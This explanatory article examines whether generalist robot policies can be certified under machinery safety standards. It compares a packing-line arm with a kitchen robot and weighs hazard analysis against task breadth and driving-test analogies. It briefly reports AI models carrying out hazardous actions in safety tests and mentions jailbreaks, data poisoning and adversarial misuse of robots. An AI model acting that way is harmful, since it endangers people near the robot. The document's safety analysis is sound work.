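# Can generalist robot policies be certified for safety-critical work? Task breadth, specialist controllers and safety assurance

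## What does it mean to certify a robot controller?

A robot controller is the software and electronics that turn sensor readings and a goal into motion. Certifying one means formally stating, based on evidence, that the controller or the machine that contains it meets a set of safety requirements. Engineers have long known how to do this for machines with one job, but it is an open question whether their methods can be extended to a single learned model that does many jobs on request.

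Two robots will serve as examples. One is an arm in a fenced cell at the end of a packing line. It stacks cartons from a conveyor onto a pallet all day, and a gate in the fence lets a worker in to clear jams. The other is a two-armed mobile robot in a family kitchen. Someone has just told it to "clean up", but nobody listed beforehand what that might involve. It may have to load plates, put a knife in a drawer, or work out whether the clear liquid in a glass is water or bleach.

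### Generalist policies and specialist controllers

In robotics, a policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A generalist policy is a single learned model that turns observations and an open-ended instruction into robot actions across many tasks. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the aim as "one unified model", which usually takes in camera images and ordinary language. A specialist controller does one task, or a short fixed list of tasks, under stated conditions, and may be a neural network or a hand-written program. The box-stacking arm runs a specialist controller, and the kitchen robot needs a generalist policy.

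Breadth comes in degrees, though. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) divide robot control into five levels. The lowest is fixed trajectories, followed by programs that adjust to sensor readings, solutions for one problem on one hardware setup, and broadly pretrained models that engineers can adapt to a new task with little work. They reserve the word "generalist" for the highest level, where a robot takes on a new task from a high-level instruction or a demonstration, and they hold that the field has yet to reach it. Most papers use the word more loosely, for any model that handles many tasks, and this looser sense is more useful for questions of safety.

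The best-known design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps images and an instruction directly to robot motion. *Embodied at Sea* (2026) describes one example, Physical Intelligence's π0. In π0, a large pretrained vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction. A second network, the "action expert", uses the first network's internal representation to generate motion commands, which a low-level control system carries out at the joints.

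A world-action model (WAM) also predicts how the scene will change, often using a network originally trained to generate video, and produces actions to match. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which WAMs handled noise, altered lighting and rearranged scenes better than VLAs did, but remained vulnerable to geometric shifts and took longer to respond.

In an agentic manipulation policy, a general-purpose AI model of the kind people use for writing software operates the arm through code. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, a system built at Apple in which the model writes Python that reads the cameras and commands a path of timed gripper positions. The model then observes the result and writes the next piece of code. The surrounding software rejects motions that are too fast or out of reach,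 but leaves collision checking to the model. Successful trials on a real arm took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of model reasoning. The model cannot revise a motion already under way. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent connected to a robot that follows much the same loop of programming, moving and revising.

If the stacking arm's program is hand-written, an inspector could read it and find the line that sets where a carton goes, but a VLA or a WAM has no such line. An agentic policy produces readable code, but only after the task has begun.

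The word "specialist" has two senses in this literature. In *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), a study of robot hands, each specialist learns to handle one object, and a single generalist handles all ten. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also uses the word narrowly, for models that each learn from one benchmark's data. Bagherieh and colleagues call all VLAs and WAMs specialists, however many tasks they serve, because developers train them only for robot control. Their "generalist" is a general-purpose AI model. The same VLA can therefore be a generalist in one paper and a specialist in another. When Bagherieh and colleagues report that generalists manipulate objects more reliably than specialists, they are comparing two kinds of policy that are both generalists in the first sense, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with a controller built only to stack boxes.

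### Hazards, failures and safety functions

In its draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on assessing and reducing the risks of machinery, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. One hazard of the stacking arm is that it could crush a person against the pallet. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A burst carton is not harm under this definition, which excludes damage to property, and neither is a half-finished pallet. We therefore cannot judge how safe a robot is from how often it completes its tasks alone.

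A risk assessment begins with the limits of the machine. The designer specifies the intended use, as described in the machine's instructions, and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning easily predicted departures from those instructions, such as a worker climbing the fence instead of walking to the gate. The limits also include the space the arm can reach, the people who come near it and their training, and the materials it handles. After setting these limits, the designer identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk of each, and reduces the risks that are too high. Measures to reduce risk follow a fixed order. For the arm, the designer would first try a lighter or slower design, then fence off any remaining hazards, and rely on the manual only for risks that the fence could not prevent.

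Roboticists can easily misread the word "task" in the ISO standard, which defines it as something a person does on or near the machine, such as clearing a jam. A safety engineer and a robot laboratory would therefore list different things as tasks.

People who work on autonomous systems also use the term operational domain, which means the conditions in which somebody claims a system is safe. The arm's domain might be limited to dry cartons of up to 20 kilograms, a level floor, indoor light, and nobody inside the fence while the arm runs. They also use the term safety case, or assurance case, for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The arm's safety case might claim that the moving arm cannot strike anyone. The argument would be that the gate cannot open without stopping the arm, and the evidence would include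 circuit diagrams, failure calculations and measured stopping times.

Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, report what six British regulatory and assurance bodies said about such arguments at a workshop in Manchester. The difficulties they raised included making sure that the description of the operational domain and its boundaries is complete and correct. They expected the evidence to include tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other.

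The stacking cell has that independence by design. When the worker opens the gate, a switch signals a safety controller, which stops the drives. This protective stop is a safety function, a function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. If the gate switch sticks and the arm keeps moving with a person inside, that is a dangerous failure, whereas putting a carton in the wrong place is a task failure. Engineers rate safety functions under ISO 13849-1, which applies only to the safety-related part of the control system (ISO, 2023, introduction). The stacking program needs no rating as long as no safety function depends on it.

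### How reliable must a safety function be?

Engineers grade safety functions on two scales. ISO 13849-1 has performance levels from PL a, the least demanding, to PL e. The parallel standard IEC 62061 has safety integrity levels, and machinery uses SIL 1 to SIL 3. Each level corresponds to a range of permitted dangerous failures per hour. The figures below come from *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide by the German electrical industry association ZVEI, and *IEC 62061*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz. The third column converts the upper end of each range into years of continuous running.

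| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper end, one failure in about | Examples of safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | Emergency stop of an industrial robot |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | Protective stop, enabling function, reduced speed |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | The same functions as PL d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | Safeguards on presses and paper guillotines |

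The robot examples are the default levels in ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot applications, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists them. The enabling function keeps the arm live only while a nearby operator holds a switch, and reduced speed means at most 250 millimetres per second. An emergency stop may meet either PL c or the lower SIL 1. It has a lower grade than the gate because it is a back-up that a person presses when something has already gone wrong, while the gate has to work every time somebody walks in. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), works through circuits for a press and a paper-cutting guillotine at PL e, the top of the scale and the counterpart of SIL 3.

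Where a standard gives no default, the level depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether a person is exposed to the hazard often or for long, and whether that person could get out of the way. The stacking arm could kill. Suppose a worker goes in twice a shift for a minute or so, and the arm moves at more than a metre per second, which is too fast to dodge by the criteria ZVEI gives. The level is then PL d. If the worker had to go in every ten minutes, the level would be PL e for the same arm.

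The figures in the table cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that welds shut, and engineers calculate them from data on how long components last. Meeting them would not show that a kitchen robot running a learned policy hurts someone less than once in a million hours. DGUV separates random hardware failures from systematic faults, which are present from the design onwards and include errors in software. For systematic faults, the standards prescribe careful methods of development and checking, which grow stricter as the level rises. A network can mistake a child's hand for a dishcloth while every component works as its maker intended, so data on component lifetimes cannot predict how often the mistake occurs.

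### What "certified" can mean

A seller who calls a robot certified may mean a component, a whole application, or the model that drives the robot.

Component certificates are the most precise. They state that a part, such as a gate switch, laser scanner or safety controller, can perform a given safety function at a given level. Specialised test bodies issue them, including DGUV Test, which belongs to the German accident insurers. Some of these bodies are also "notified bodies", which European governments put forward for official conformity assessments. The part can also be software, which the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), counts among possible safety components. An arm whose protective stop holds a PL d certificate can truthfully be called "certified", even if nobody has examined the policy that controls the arm.

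A claim that a robot application conforms covers the robot together with its gripper, workpieces, task program, surroundings and use. European law treats the bare arm as "partly completed machinery" because it cannot perform a specific application on its own, and the arm's maker supplies only a declaration of incorporation. The integrator, the company that joins arm, conveyor and fence into a working cell, is the manufacturer of the finished machine. It draws up the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. ISO writes the standards but issues no certificates. An integrator that follows ISO 10218-2 gains a legal presumption that the cell meets the safety requirements the standard covers. That presumption dates from 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, and applies under the older Machinery Directive of 2006.

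Manufacturers assess much of this conformity themselves. The European Union's regulation obliges them to carry out the assessment "or have it carried out", and reserves special procedures for listed categories of machinery with a serious potential risk. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists routes ranging from internal production control, in which the manufacturer does the checking, to type-examination, in which a notified body examines the design. DGUV notes that under the 2006 directive even safety-related control logic can go without an outside examination if its maker follows the harmonised standards. The CE mark on the stacking cell thus probably reflects only the integrator's judgement. Even so, the new regulation obliges the manufacturer to keep the technical file for at least ten years, and to give the authorities the source code or programming logic if they need it to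 check compliance.

The standard for the stacking cell, ISO 10218-2, does not cover the kitchen robot. ISO (2025) excludes household consumer products and service robots in places open to the public from that standard, so the default levels in the table do not apply to the kitchen robot.

Neither the machinery standards nor the regulation contains a procedure for certifying that a model is safe for any use, in any robot body and under any instruction, and no notified body can issue such a certificate under them. The regulation ties safety to the intended use and reasonably foreseeable conditions. An assessment under ISO 12100 starts from the limits of a particular machine, and network weights have no reach, payload or gripper from which to estimate an injury. A developer's published test results for a model may be valuable evidence in an integrator's safety case, but the case has to concern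 an application. For the kitchen robot, someone would first have to define what "clean up" includes.

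## Does an open-ended list of tasks make certification harder?

Nobody can write down everything that "clean up" might mean. One line of argument holds that this alone makes the kitchen robot harder to certify than the stacking arm:

1. Engineers find a machine's hazards by going through its tasks.
2. A robot that takes open-ended instructions has no complete list of tasks.
3. Therefore nobody can show that its hazard analysis is complete.

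Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, hold something close to this. They describe conventional hazard analysis as a method that enumerates risks for a finite list of functions, while a robot that follows everyday language has an effectively infinite list. But the third line does not yet show that the robot cannot be certified. That takes a further premise, which usually goes unstated:

4. A certificate requires a hazard analysis that somebody can show to be complete.

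The fourth premise is the weakest, but the first two also need some repair.

### Do engineers find hazards by going through tasks?

Safety analyses often start from a list of tasks, but they don't have to. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and other high-hazard industries, starts from the controllers in a system, the commands they issue and the feedback they receive. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains, the analyst looks for commands that could be unsafe and traces them to causes such as late feedback or a wrong model of the surroundings.

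At this level the kitchen robot can only move and open or close its grippers. This short list of commands cannot replace the endless list of tasks, because a command is only unsafe in some circumstances. Opening the gripper is harmless over a worktop, for example, but dangerous when it holds a hot pan above a crawling child. The analyst still has to say what the robot might be holding and who might be nearby, and that depends on what people ask it to do.

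So a weaker form of the first premise holds. Every hazard analysis method needs a description of the work at some point, whatever it starts from. Skipping the analysis doesn't solve the problem either. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which concerns advanced AI systems in general, argues that a safety case cannot give high assurance unless someone has searched for hazards systematically.

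### Two hazard lists

The table gives a shortened hazard analysis for each robot. Two of the kitchen hazards, the toy box and the hob, come from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a set of tests that pair an ordinary request with a danger hidden in the scene. The hazard of mixing cleaning agents comes from *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | How it could injure someone | What the analyst must know | Possible measure |
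|---|---|---|---|
| **Stacking arm:** move a carton | The arm crushes a person against the pallet | Reach, speed, stopping time | Fence, with a gate that stops the drives |
| Move a carton | The carton flies out of the gripper | Carton weight, grip strength, top speed | Gripper that holds when power fails |
| Build the stack | The stack topples onto a worker | Carton size, stack height | Height limit |
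| Restart after a jam | The arm moves with a worker inside | Position of the restart button | Restart only from outside the fence |
| **Kitchen robot:** load the plates | A plate breaks and cuts someone | Grip force, strength of the plate | Force limit |
| Put the knife down | The knife lands in a child's toy box, the only free space | What each surface is for, and who uses it | Rule about knives and children |
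| Pour away a clear liquid | Bleach meets ammonia and gives off toxic gas | Contents of the glass and the sink | Ban on pouring unknown liquids |
| Put down a spray can | The can heats up on a hob that was on a minute ago | What the robot has just done | Rule about sprays and hobs |
| Whatever else "clean up" means | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first list is finite, and an assessor can check it for missing rows against the task program, the layout drawing and the carton specification. The integrator may still have overlooked something, but everyone can see what the list was supposed to cover. Most entries in its third column are quantities that the integrator fixes at installation, whereas many of those in the kitchen list are facts about a household that change during the day.

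The second list stays open most obviously in the last row, but other rows have a similar problem. The spray can is dangerous because of the task that came before it, so the analyst has to consider tasks in sequence. Twenty tasks make 380 ordered pairs, and sequences of three add more. The knife would remain a problem even if the manufacturer fixed the list of tasks permanently, because the request itself is harmless and the danger lies in the toy box. Alt makes the general point that no specification can list every context. In his tests with a simulated arm, six general-purpose AI models carried out the hazardous action in 47% of episodes.

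### Could the manufacturer close the list?

Whether a robot's task list is open depends partly on how one counts tasks. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, but they concede that tasks are hard to count. The task of a language model that translates posts on a social platform could be "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". Similarly, the kitchen robot could be said to do one task (housework), hundreds, or only three (the commands to move, grip and let go).

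A manufacturer can declare an intended use of twenty household tasks, describe each closely enough to analyse, and leave the policy's other abilities unused. The model would still be a generalist policy, but the product would look more like a specialist. This works only if the robot refuses tasks outside the list. Owners will ask for them, since asking takes one sentence, and that makes such requests reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer would also give up much of what it wanted to sell. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the product page for a family of robot models, advertises the ability to complete tasks the model was never trained on.

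Another approach is to postpone the analysis until the instruction arrives. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which gives a language model the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do. The model then fills in a twelve-cell grid covering the physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards of the task, the environment and the user. This replaces an open-ended list of tasks with a short procedure, but the assessor now has to judge how well the language model fills in the grid.

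### Does a certificate require completeness?

Assessors ask for a systematic search for hazards within stated limits, and they accept that any hazard analysis can miss something. If they required a complete analysis, the stacking cell could not be certified. *Physical AI* notes that even STPA cannot guarantee that the analyst's model of the system is complete.

The fourth premise is therefore false as stated, and it does not follow that nobody could ever certify an open-ended robot. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that breadth makes gaps in the analysis harder to notice. The stacking arm's stated limits give the assessor something to check the analysis against, and an open-ended instruction set removes some of those limits. The size of this drawback depends on how much of the danger comes from the task rather than the machine.

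### Only an application can be validated

The committee behind ISO 10218-2 faced a similar problem because a standard for industrial robots has to serve every factory. In its introduction, ISO (2025) acknowledges that robot applications are too varied for it to list all significant hazards. The standard therefore sets general requirements and leaves the specific analysis to whoever builds each application.

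For the same reason, the 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot", or cobot, which manufacturers have long applied to light, force-limited arms to mean that they can work beside people without a fence. ISO explains that integrators can develop, verify and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot by itself. Rosanne Jessop, who runs the Australian and New Zealand branch of the safety company Pilz, told Packaging News that the same robot can stand in a fenced cell or in an open space, and that only the application differs. The load matters as well. In ISO's example, a small hot metal bolt can hurt someone, while a large box of paper tissues cannot.

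*Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) explains that the 2011 edition covered the robot and its end effector (the gripper or tool) and only implied the rest of the application, which the new edition covers explicitly. Nelson Shea chaired the ISO group that wrote the earlier specification for collaborative robots.

A generalist policy does not fit the definition of an application well. If users give it open-ended instructions, the task and the workpiece are both unknown when the integrator signs the declaration of conformity. An integrator who wants to use such a policy in a factory therefore has to decide beforehand which parts the robot will handle and what it will do with them. The standard does not cover home kitchens, but the same reasoning applies there because objects such as knives are just as dangerous.

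Reichwein (2026) goes further in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, arguing that the standard has no place for a policy that moves freely between robots and jobs, because such a policy "generates applications" faster than anyone can qualify them. His company has a commercial interest in the question. The claim goes too far, because the standard has always had a place for general-purpose components. It defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator, and manufacturers sell the bare arm before anyone has assessed its eventual use. A policy sold separately from any application could have the same status.

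However, ISO 10218 has no counterpart for a set of network weights. ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the arm, specifies which safety functions the arm's manufacturer must supply. Nelson Shea counts more than twenty in the 2025 edition, against just a few in 2011. An integrator can therefore rely on the arm's rated speed limit without taking the arm apart to check it. *ARC* (2026) points out that tests of a model's behaviour, by contrast, do not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

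### One checkpoint, several bodies

Google DeepMind's robot models show that one policy can now control quite different robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced a vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls both a walking humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, and a two-armed Franka Duo. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, which draws on DeepMind's announcement, a single checkpoint (one saved set of weights) controlled the Apollo 2 with two different makes of hand and the Franka with a two-fingered gripper.

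A hazard analysis would treat these as three different machines. The humanoid can fall on someone, while the Franka in these demonstrations stands still. A hand with 22 joints has more places to trap a finger than a gripper with two jaws. Success rates also vary widely. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces DeepMind's figures, in which the Franka managed precise insertion in 89.6% of attempts and the Apollo 2 picked objects up from the floor in 45.7%. The tasks differ too, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the body, and a failed attempt is not necessarily dangerous. But they do show that a good result on one robot is weak evidence about another.

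Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a smaller VLA in the same family, reports safety evaluations "for specific physical embodiments", mostly two-armed robots that stand in place. It excludes the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control from its scope, and recommends safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. An earlier page from the company, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, says the previous generation stops work when a person comes near, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

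How much an integrator has to requalify after a change depends on which claims it affects. Suppose the stacking arm gets a heavier gripper and takes longer to stop. A person walking in at 1.6 metres per second covers another 16 centimetres for every tenth of a second added to the stopping time. The integrator has to measure the stopping time again, check the distance from the gate to the arm, and look for new places where the gripper could trap a hand. With a new robot body, the integrator would have to repeat nearly all of the analysis.

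If the stacking arm's policy gets new weights, the gate switch and the safety controller work exactly as before, so the claim that nobody can be inside while the arm moves still stands. The integrator would need to recheck only the claims that relied on the policy, such as how high the arm builds the stack. The kitchen has no fence, and the claim that the robot will not mix cleaning agents may rest entirely on the weights. Any update would then put that claim in doubt, even one that improves the robot's average performance.

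Fast adaptation makes this more pressing. Parada reports that the on-device model can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This changes both the robot body and the model's weights. On a Dexmate, one of the new robots in the model card, adaptation raised the success rate from 24.4% to 75.6%. A safety case would also need before-and-after figures for injuries or near misses, which the card does not give.

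### Hazards that depend on meaning

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of generalist robots into three groups. Contextual hazards depend on the robot's situation, and may be physical, such as a collision, or semantic, such as serving peanuts to someone allergic to them. Misalignment covers behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm. Adversarial actors misuse the robot or attack its software.

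Physical hazards are convenient to express mathematically. If x is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, and F is the set of unsafe states, the robot is safe as long as x never enters F. For the stacking arm, x might contain the position and speed of every joint and the position of any person nearby, and F would contain every state in which the person is closer than the arm's stopping distance. Control engineers have developed many ways of keeping x out of F, some with proofs.

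A glass of water and a glass of bleach in the kitchen can have the same position, shape and weight, so a purely geometric description gives them the same x. If F includes that x, the robot refuses to pour away water, and if F excludes it, the robot may pour bleach into a sink full of ammonia. No choice of F gets both cases right, because the description leaves out which liquid is in the glass.

An engineer can solve this pair of cases by adding a variable for what the glass contains. But a bowl of peanuts is safe for one guest and dangerous for another, so x must also include everyone's allergies. An uncut blueberry is dangerous for a one-year-old, so x must include their ages too. An engineer can handle each semantic hazard once somebody has thought of it, but Sinha and colleagues judge it infeasible to list them all. They consider it extremely hard even to define a state space that captures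 both the physics and the meaning of a scene. The robot would also be unable to measure some of the variables. Without a sense of smell, it cannot detect spoiled milk, however carefully the engineer defines "spoiled".

Delayed harm also makes certification harder. In one of Alt's tests, someone asks the robot to peel a tatty label off a white canister. The canister holds caustic soda, and the label is the only warning. Removing it causes no immediate harm, but someone may be injured weeks later when they open the canister. Sinha and colleagues treat physical and semantic safety as the ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context and the harm tends to come later.

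Their other two groups matter less for certification than their prominence suggests. Much of what they list under misalignment, such as crushing a bag of crisps or making a rude gesture, injures nobody, so it is not harm as ISO 12100 defines it. The same is true of most of the social hazards that Meng and Cruz (2026) describe in *Initiation Safety*, such as robots greeting people at the wrong moment. They contrast such robots with fixed-task machines, whose makers deal mostly with collisions and excess force and can calibrate for them once. They also ask whether homes, shops and clinics each need a separate safety case, which they surely do if only applications can be validated.

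Misuse does bear on certification, because risk assessments already have to cover foreseeable misuse. A worker has to climb a fence or tamper with a switch to misuse the stacking arm, but may be able to misuse the kitchen robot just by asking it to do something unsafe. Sinha and colleagues describe misuse ranging from users who idly test whether the robot will do something slightly unsafe to attackers who turn it into a weapon, and they note that the opportunities grow with the robot's skills.

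### Do hazards multiply as fast as tasks?

The best reply to the argument from task breadth is that analysts should count hazards instead of tasks. A robot can hurt someone in much the same ways whether it is loading plates, folding towels or carrying shopping, such as by hitting a person, crushing a hand or dropping something. If a thousand tasks share a few dozen hazards, an analyst can study the hazards without listing the tasks.

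Chen and colleagues base their method, ARGOS, on this idea. Experts write rules that link things and activities to physical attributes. For example, a child is unpredictable and accelerates suddenly, and a delivery needs stability. When an instruction comes in, software picks out the important words, looks up their attributes, and prompts a language model for ways those attributes could combine to injure someone. The method produced 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting scenarios and did better than two simpler ways of prompting the same model.

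The arithmetic partly supports the reply. Suppose that 30 attributes describe everything the robot handles and everyone it meets. Examining them singly, in pairs and in groups of three means checking 30 attributes, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. That is a lot of work, but the total stays the same whether the robot does a hundred tasks or a million. ISO 10218-2 offers some support from practice. It states that it cannot list every significant hazard, but it includes an annex of significant hazards, about eight pages long, that is meant to help with industrial applications of every kind.

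The reply largely succeeds for injuries from contact with the robot. How hard an arm hits someone depends on its mass, speed and stiffness, regardless of the instruction it was following. Hardware-enforced limits on speed and force therefore protect people even during tasks nobody anticipated. The tool and the load still matter, because an arm holding a knife can injure someone even with a gentle push.

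It works less well when hazards interact. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. The standard response is an emergency stop, but a sudden stop spills the soup and scalds the child. Their method's proposed fix is to limit braking when the robot carries something hot. A stop that makes the stacking arm safe can therefore injure someone in a kitchen, and an analyst who studied collisions and burns separately would miss that risk.

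The reply fails for semantic hazards, because the list of relevant attributes is itself open-ended. ARGOS can only look up attributes that an expert has entered, so if nobody has written a rule about cleaning agents, it depends on the language model to identify them unprompted. ARGOS found more hazards than the alternatives, but there was no complete list of hazards to show how many it missed. The industrial standard, ISO 10218-2, similarly does not cover the hazards of loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metals, acids and bases. A factory can keep such loads away from a robot or call in a specialist to handle them, but a robot in a family kitchen may come across bleach under the sink.

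### The case for giving up breadth

If breadth makes hazards harder to find, one response is to build narrower systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for narrower AI systems in general, and two of their arguments apply well to robots.

The first comes from the engineering of complex systems. Engineers divide a system into modules, each with a narrow and clearly stated function, so that they can test each module separately and sometimes prove it correct. The paper's example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only one thing, cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly, and a great deal of software now relies on it. A narrow module also needs fewer privileges. A stacking program does not need to open the gate, so the designer can withhold that privilege, and a fault in the program then cannot open the gate. A robot that might have to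 do anything is much harder to restrict this way.

The second argument is about specification, which means stating precisely what a module does and what it cannot safely do. Without a specification, nobody can say whether a given behaviour is an error. The paper acknowledges that specification has limits. Some tasks, plausibly including tidying a family's kitchen, are too complex for anyone to write down what counts as doing them correctly. A tool that fits one purpose too closely may also stop working when circumstances change.

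Their security argument is less convincing here, because it concerns the size of the model and its data rather than the number of tasks. They maintain that large models trained on very varied data are more vulnerable to poisoned training data and to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions. That may well be true, but under their own definition, a system with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers users only a few services. Restricting the kitchen robot to twenty tasks would shorten the hazard list without making the network any smaller or easier to inspect.

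El-Mhamdi and colleagues also take seriously a statistical counterargument, Stein's paradox. Someone who estimates three or more unrelated quantities can achieve a lower total expected error by pooling the data than by estimating each one separately. This suggests that a model trained on many tasks might beat a collection of specialists. They reply that pooling requires more computation and lets bad data spread. The guarantee is also limited for safety purposes because it covers only the total error. The error on any single quantity can rise, so a robot may get worse at handling knives even as its overall performance at housework improves.

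## Is a driving test a good model for certifying a learned controller?

People have broad abilities too, and regulators do not ask them to give any up. Someone who passes a short driving test may drive on roads that were not part of it, and nobody first lists everything that person might do with a car. If this is enough for people, a similar test might be enough for a learned policy, whatever else the policy can do.

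### How people qualify for dangerous work

Licences for people are usually narrow. An ordinary car licence does not cover heavy lorries or buses. New drivers in the United States also get their licences in stages (Sivak and Schoettle, 2015, *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*). They start with a permit for supervised driving, then get a restricted licence that generally excludes driving alone at night, and then a full licence.

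Pilots qualify for particular kinds of aircraft. Under the US federal regulation *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* (eCFR), a pilot in command generally needs a rating for the category of aircraft, such as aeroplanes, and often for a class within it, such as single-engine. Large aircraft and jets also require a rating for the specific type. Some equipment, including tailwheels and night vision goggles, requires extra training and an instructor's endorsement. For airline transport pilots, *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency* ties the practical test to a particular category, class or type.

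The forklift rule comes closest to the way engineers assess a robot, because it covers the workplace as well as the machine. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to train operators on the truck's controls, capacity and stability, and on the workplace's floors, loads, pedestrians, narrow aisles and ramps. A trainer evaluates the operator in that workplace, and the employer certifies the result. Operators need refresher training after a near miss, when they move to a different type of truck, or when the workplace changes in a way that could affect safety, and they need a new evaluation at least every three years. Rough-terrain forklifts and sit-down counterbalanced trucks count as different types, but under OSHA guidance, operators normally need no new training for the same type of truck from another manufacturer.

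OSHA does not rely on the certificate alone. Its *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift) » Training Assistance* states that training alone will not eliminate accidents, and recommends combining it with supervision, maintenance and suitable building design.

### Proposals to test automated drivers

Sivak and Schoettle, of the University of Michigan, set out the case for making self-driving cars pass a licensing test. They compared the cars with people on vision, road rules and driving skill, the three things most driving tests cover. They expected cars to pass an eye test easily in good weather but to struggle in rain and snow. They also wanted to test pattern recognition, such as spotting a fallen power line or a flooded road. No US state tests drivers on this, presumably because all humans are good at it.

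Human drivers often go slightly over the speed limit, and joining a motorway at exactly the limit can be dangerous when everyone else is going faster. An examiner would have to decide whether a self-driving car should keep to the limit or match the speed of the traffic to pass the test.

In 2024, Henry Liu, who leads a university test centre for automated vehicles, called for a national driver's test for self-driving cars. Liu wanted it to check that a car can turn left without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and detect and yield to a small pedestrian (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*).

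Liu's group has since published a detailed version, the "Driver Licensing Test", in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 scenarios, which cover 71.5% of the crash types seen in city driving. For the scenario in which another car cuts in ahead, the team measured how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins, then chose distances and speeds that range from easy to harder than 99% of those events. The car attempts each case three times and fails the whole test if it collides once.

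Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in simulation. A Tesla on a real track passed all ten cases the team tried, but these came from only two scenarios.

A second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, places the car in simulated traffic without a fixed script and estimates how often it crashes. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It also got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another vehicle edged in at a particular position relative to it, a fault that a scripted test could easily miss.

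In *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, an opinion piece in The Hill, Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire wrote that the licensing test consists of roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios. They reported that it had revealed deficiencies in several commercial systems.

### Why a licence also requires a minimum age

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer then at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in a 2016 essay that a driving test is only half of what a licence requires. The other half is a minimum age, so a twelve-year-old who drives superbly and knows every rule still cannot get a licence.

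In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)*, Koopman (2020) argues that a road test barely assesses judgement, and that a driver's age serves as a rough proxy for it. Judgement includes becoming more cautious when a situation is unpredictable, understanding consequences, and finding something reasonable to do when the unexpected happens. Examiners don't, for example, burst a tyre or disable the brakes to see how the candidate copes. Koopman considers machine learning notoriously bad at recognising when it is in an unfamiliar situation, and he knows of no way to show that a car has the judgement of a sixteen-year-old. As a substitute for age, he would ask for evidence that the developers followed a rigorous engineering process.

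Koopman has since extended the argument to robots in general. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports a conference talk in which he discussed household robots as well as robotaxis. He called it "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". In a podcast interview, Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, he explained that bug-free software can still be dangerous if its designers overlooked a hazard. He imagined a rental scooter that jams on its brake when the payment system registers the rider as unpaid, without checking whether the scooter is moving. A test ride on a paid-up scooter would never reveal the problem.

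Liu and Koopman both support using a driving test. Liu presents his as a minimum standard and concedes that no test could prevent every crash, while Koopman wants a road test to be one part of certification. They differ mainly over what the examiner should look at. Liu and colleagues treat the car as a black box, and they consider this a strength because it is fair to every manufacturer. Koopman wants to examine how the developers designed the car.

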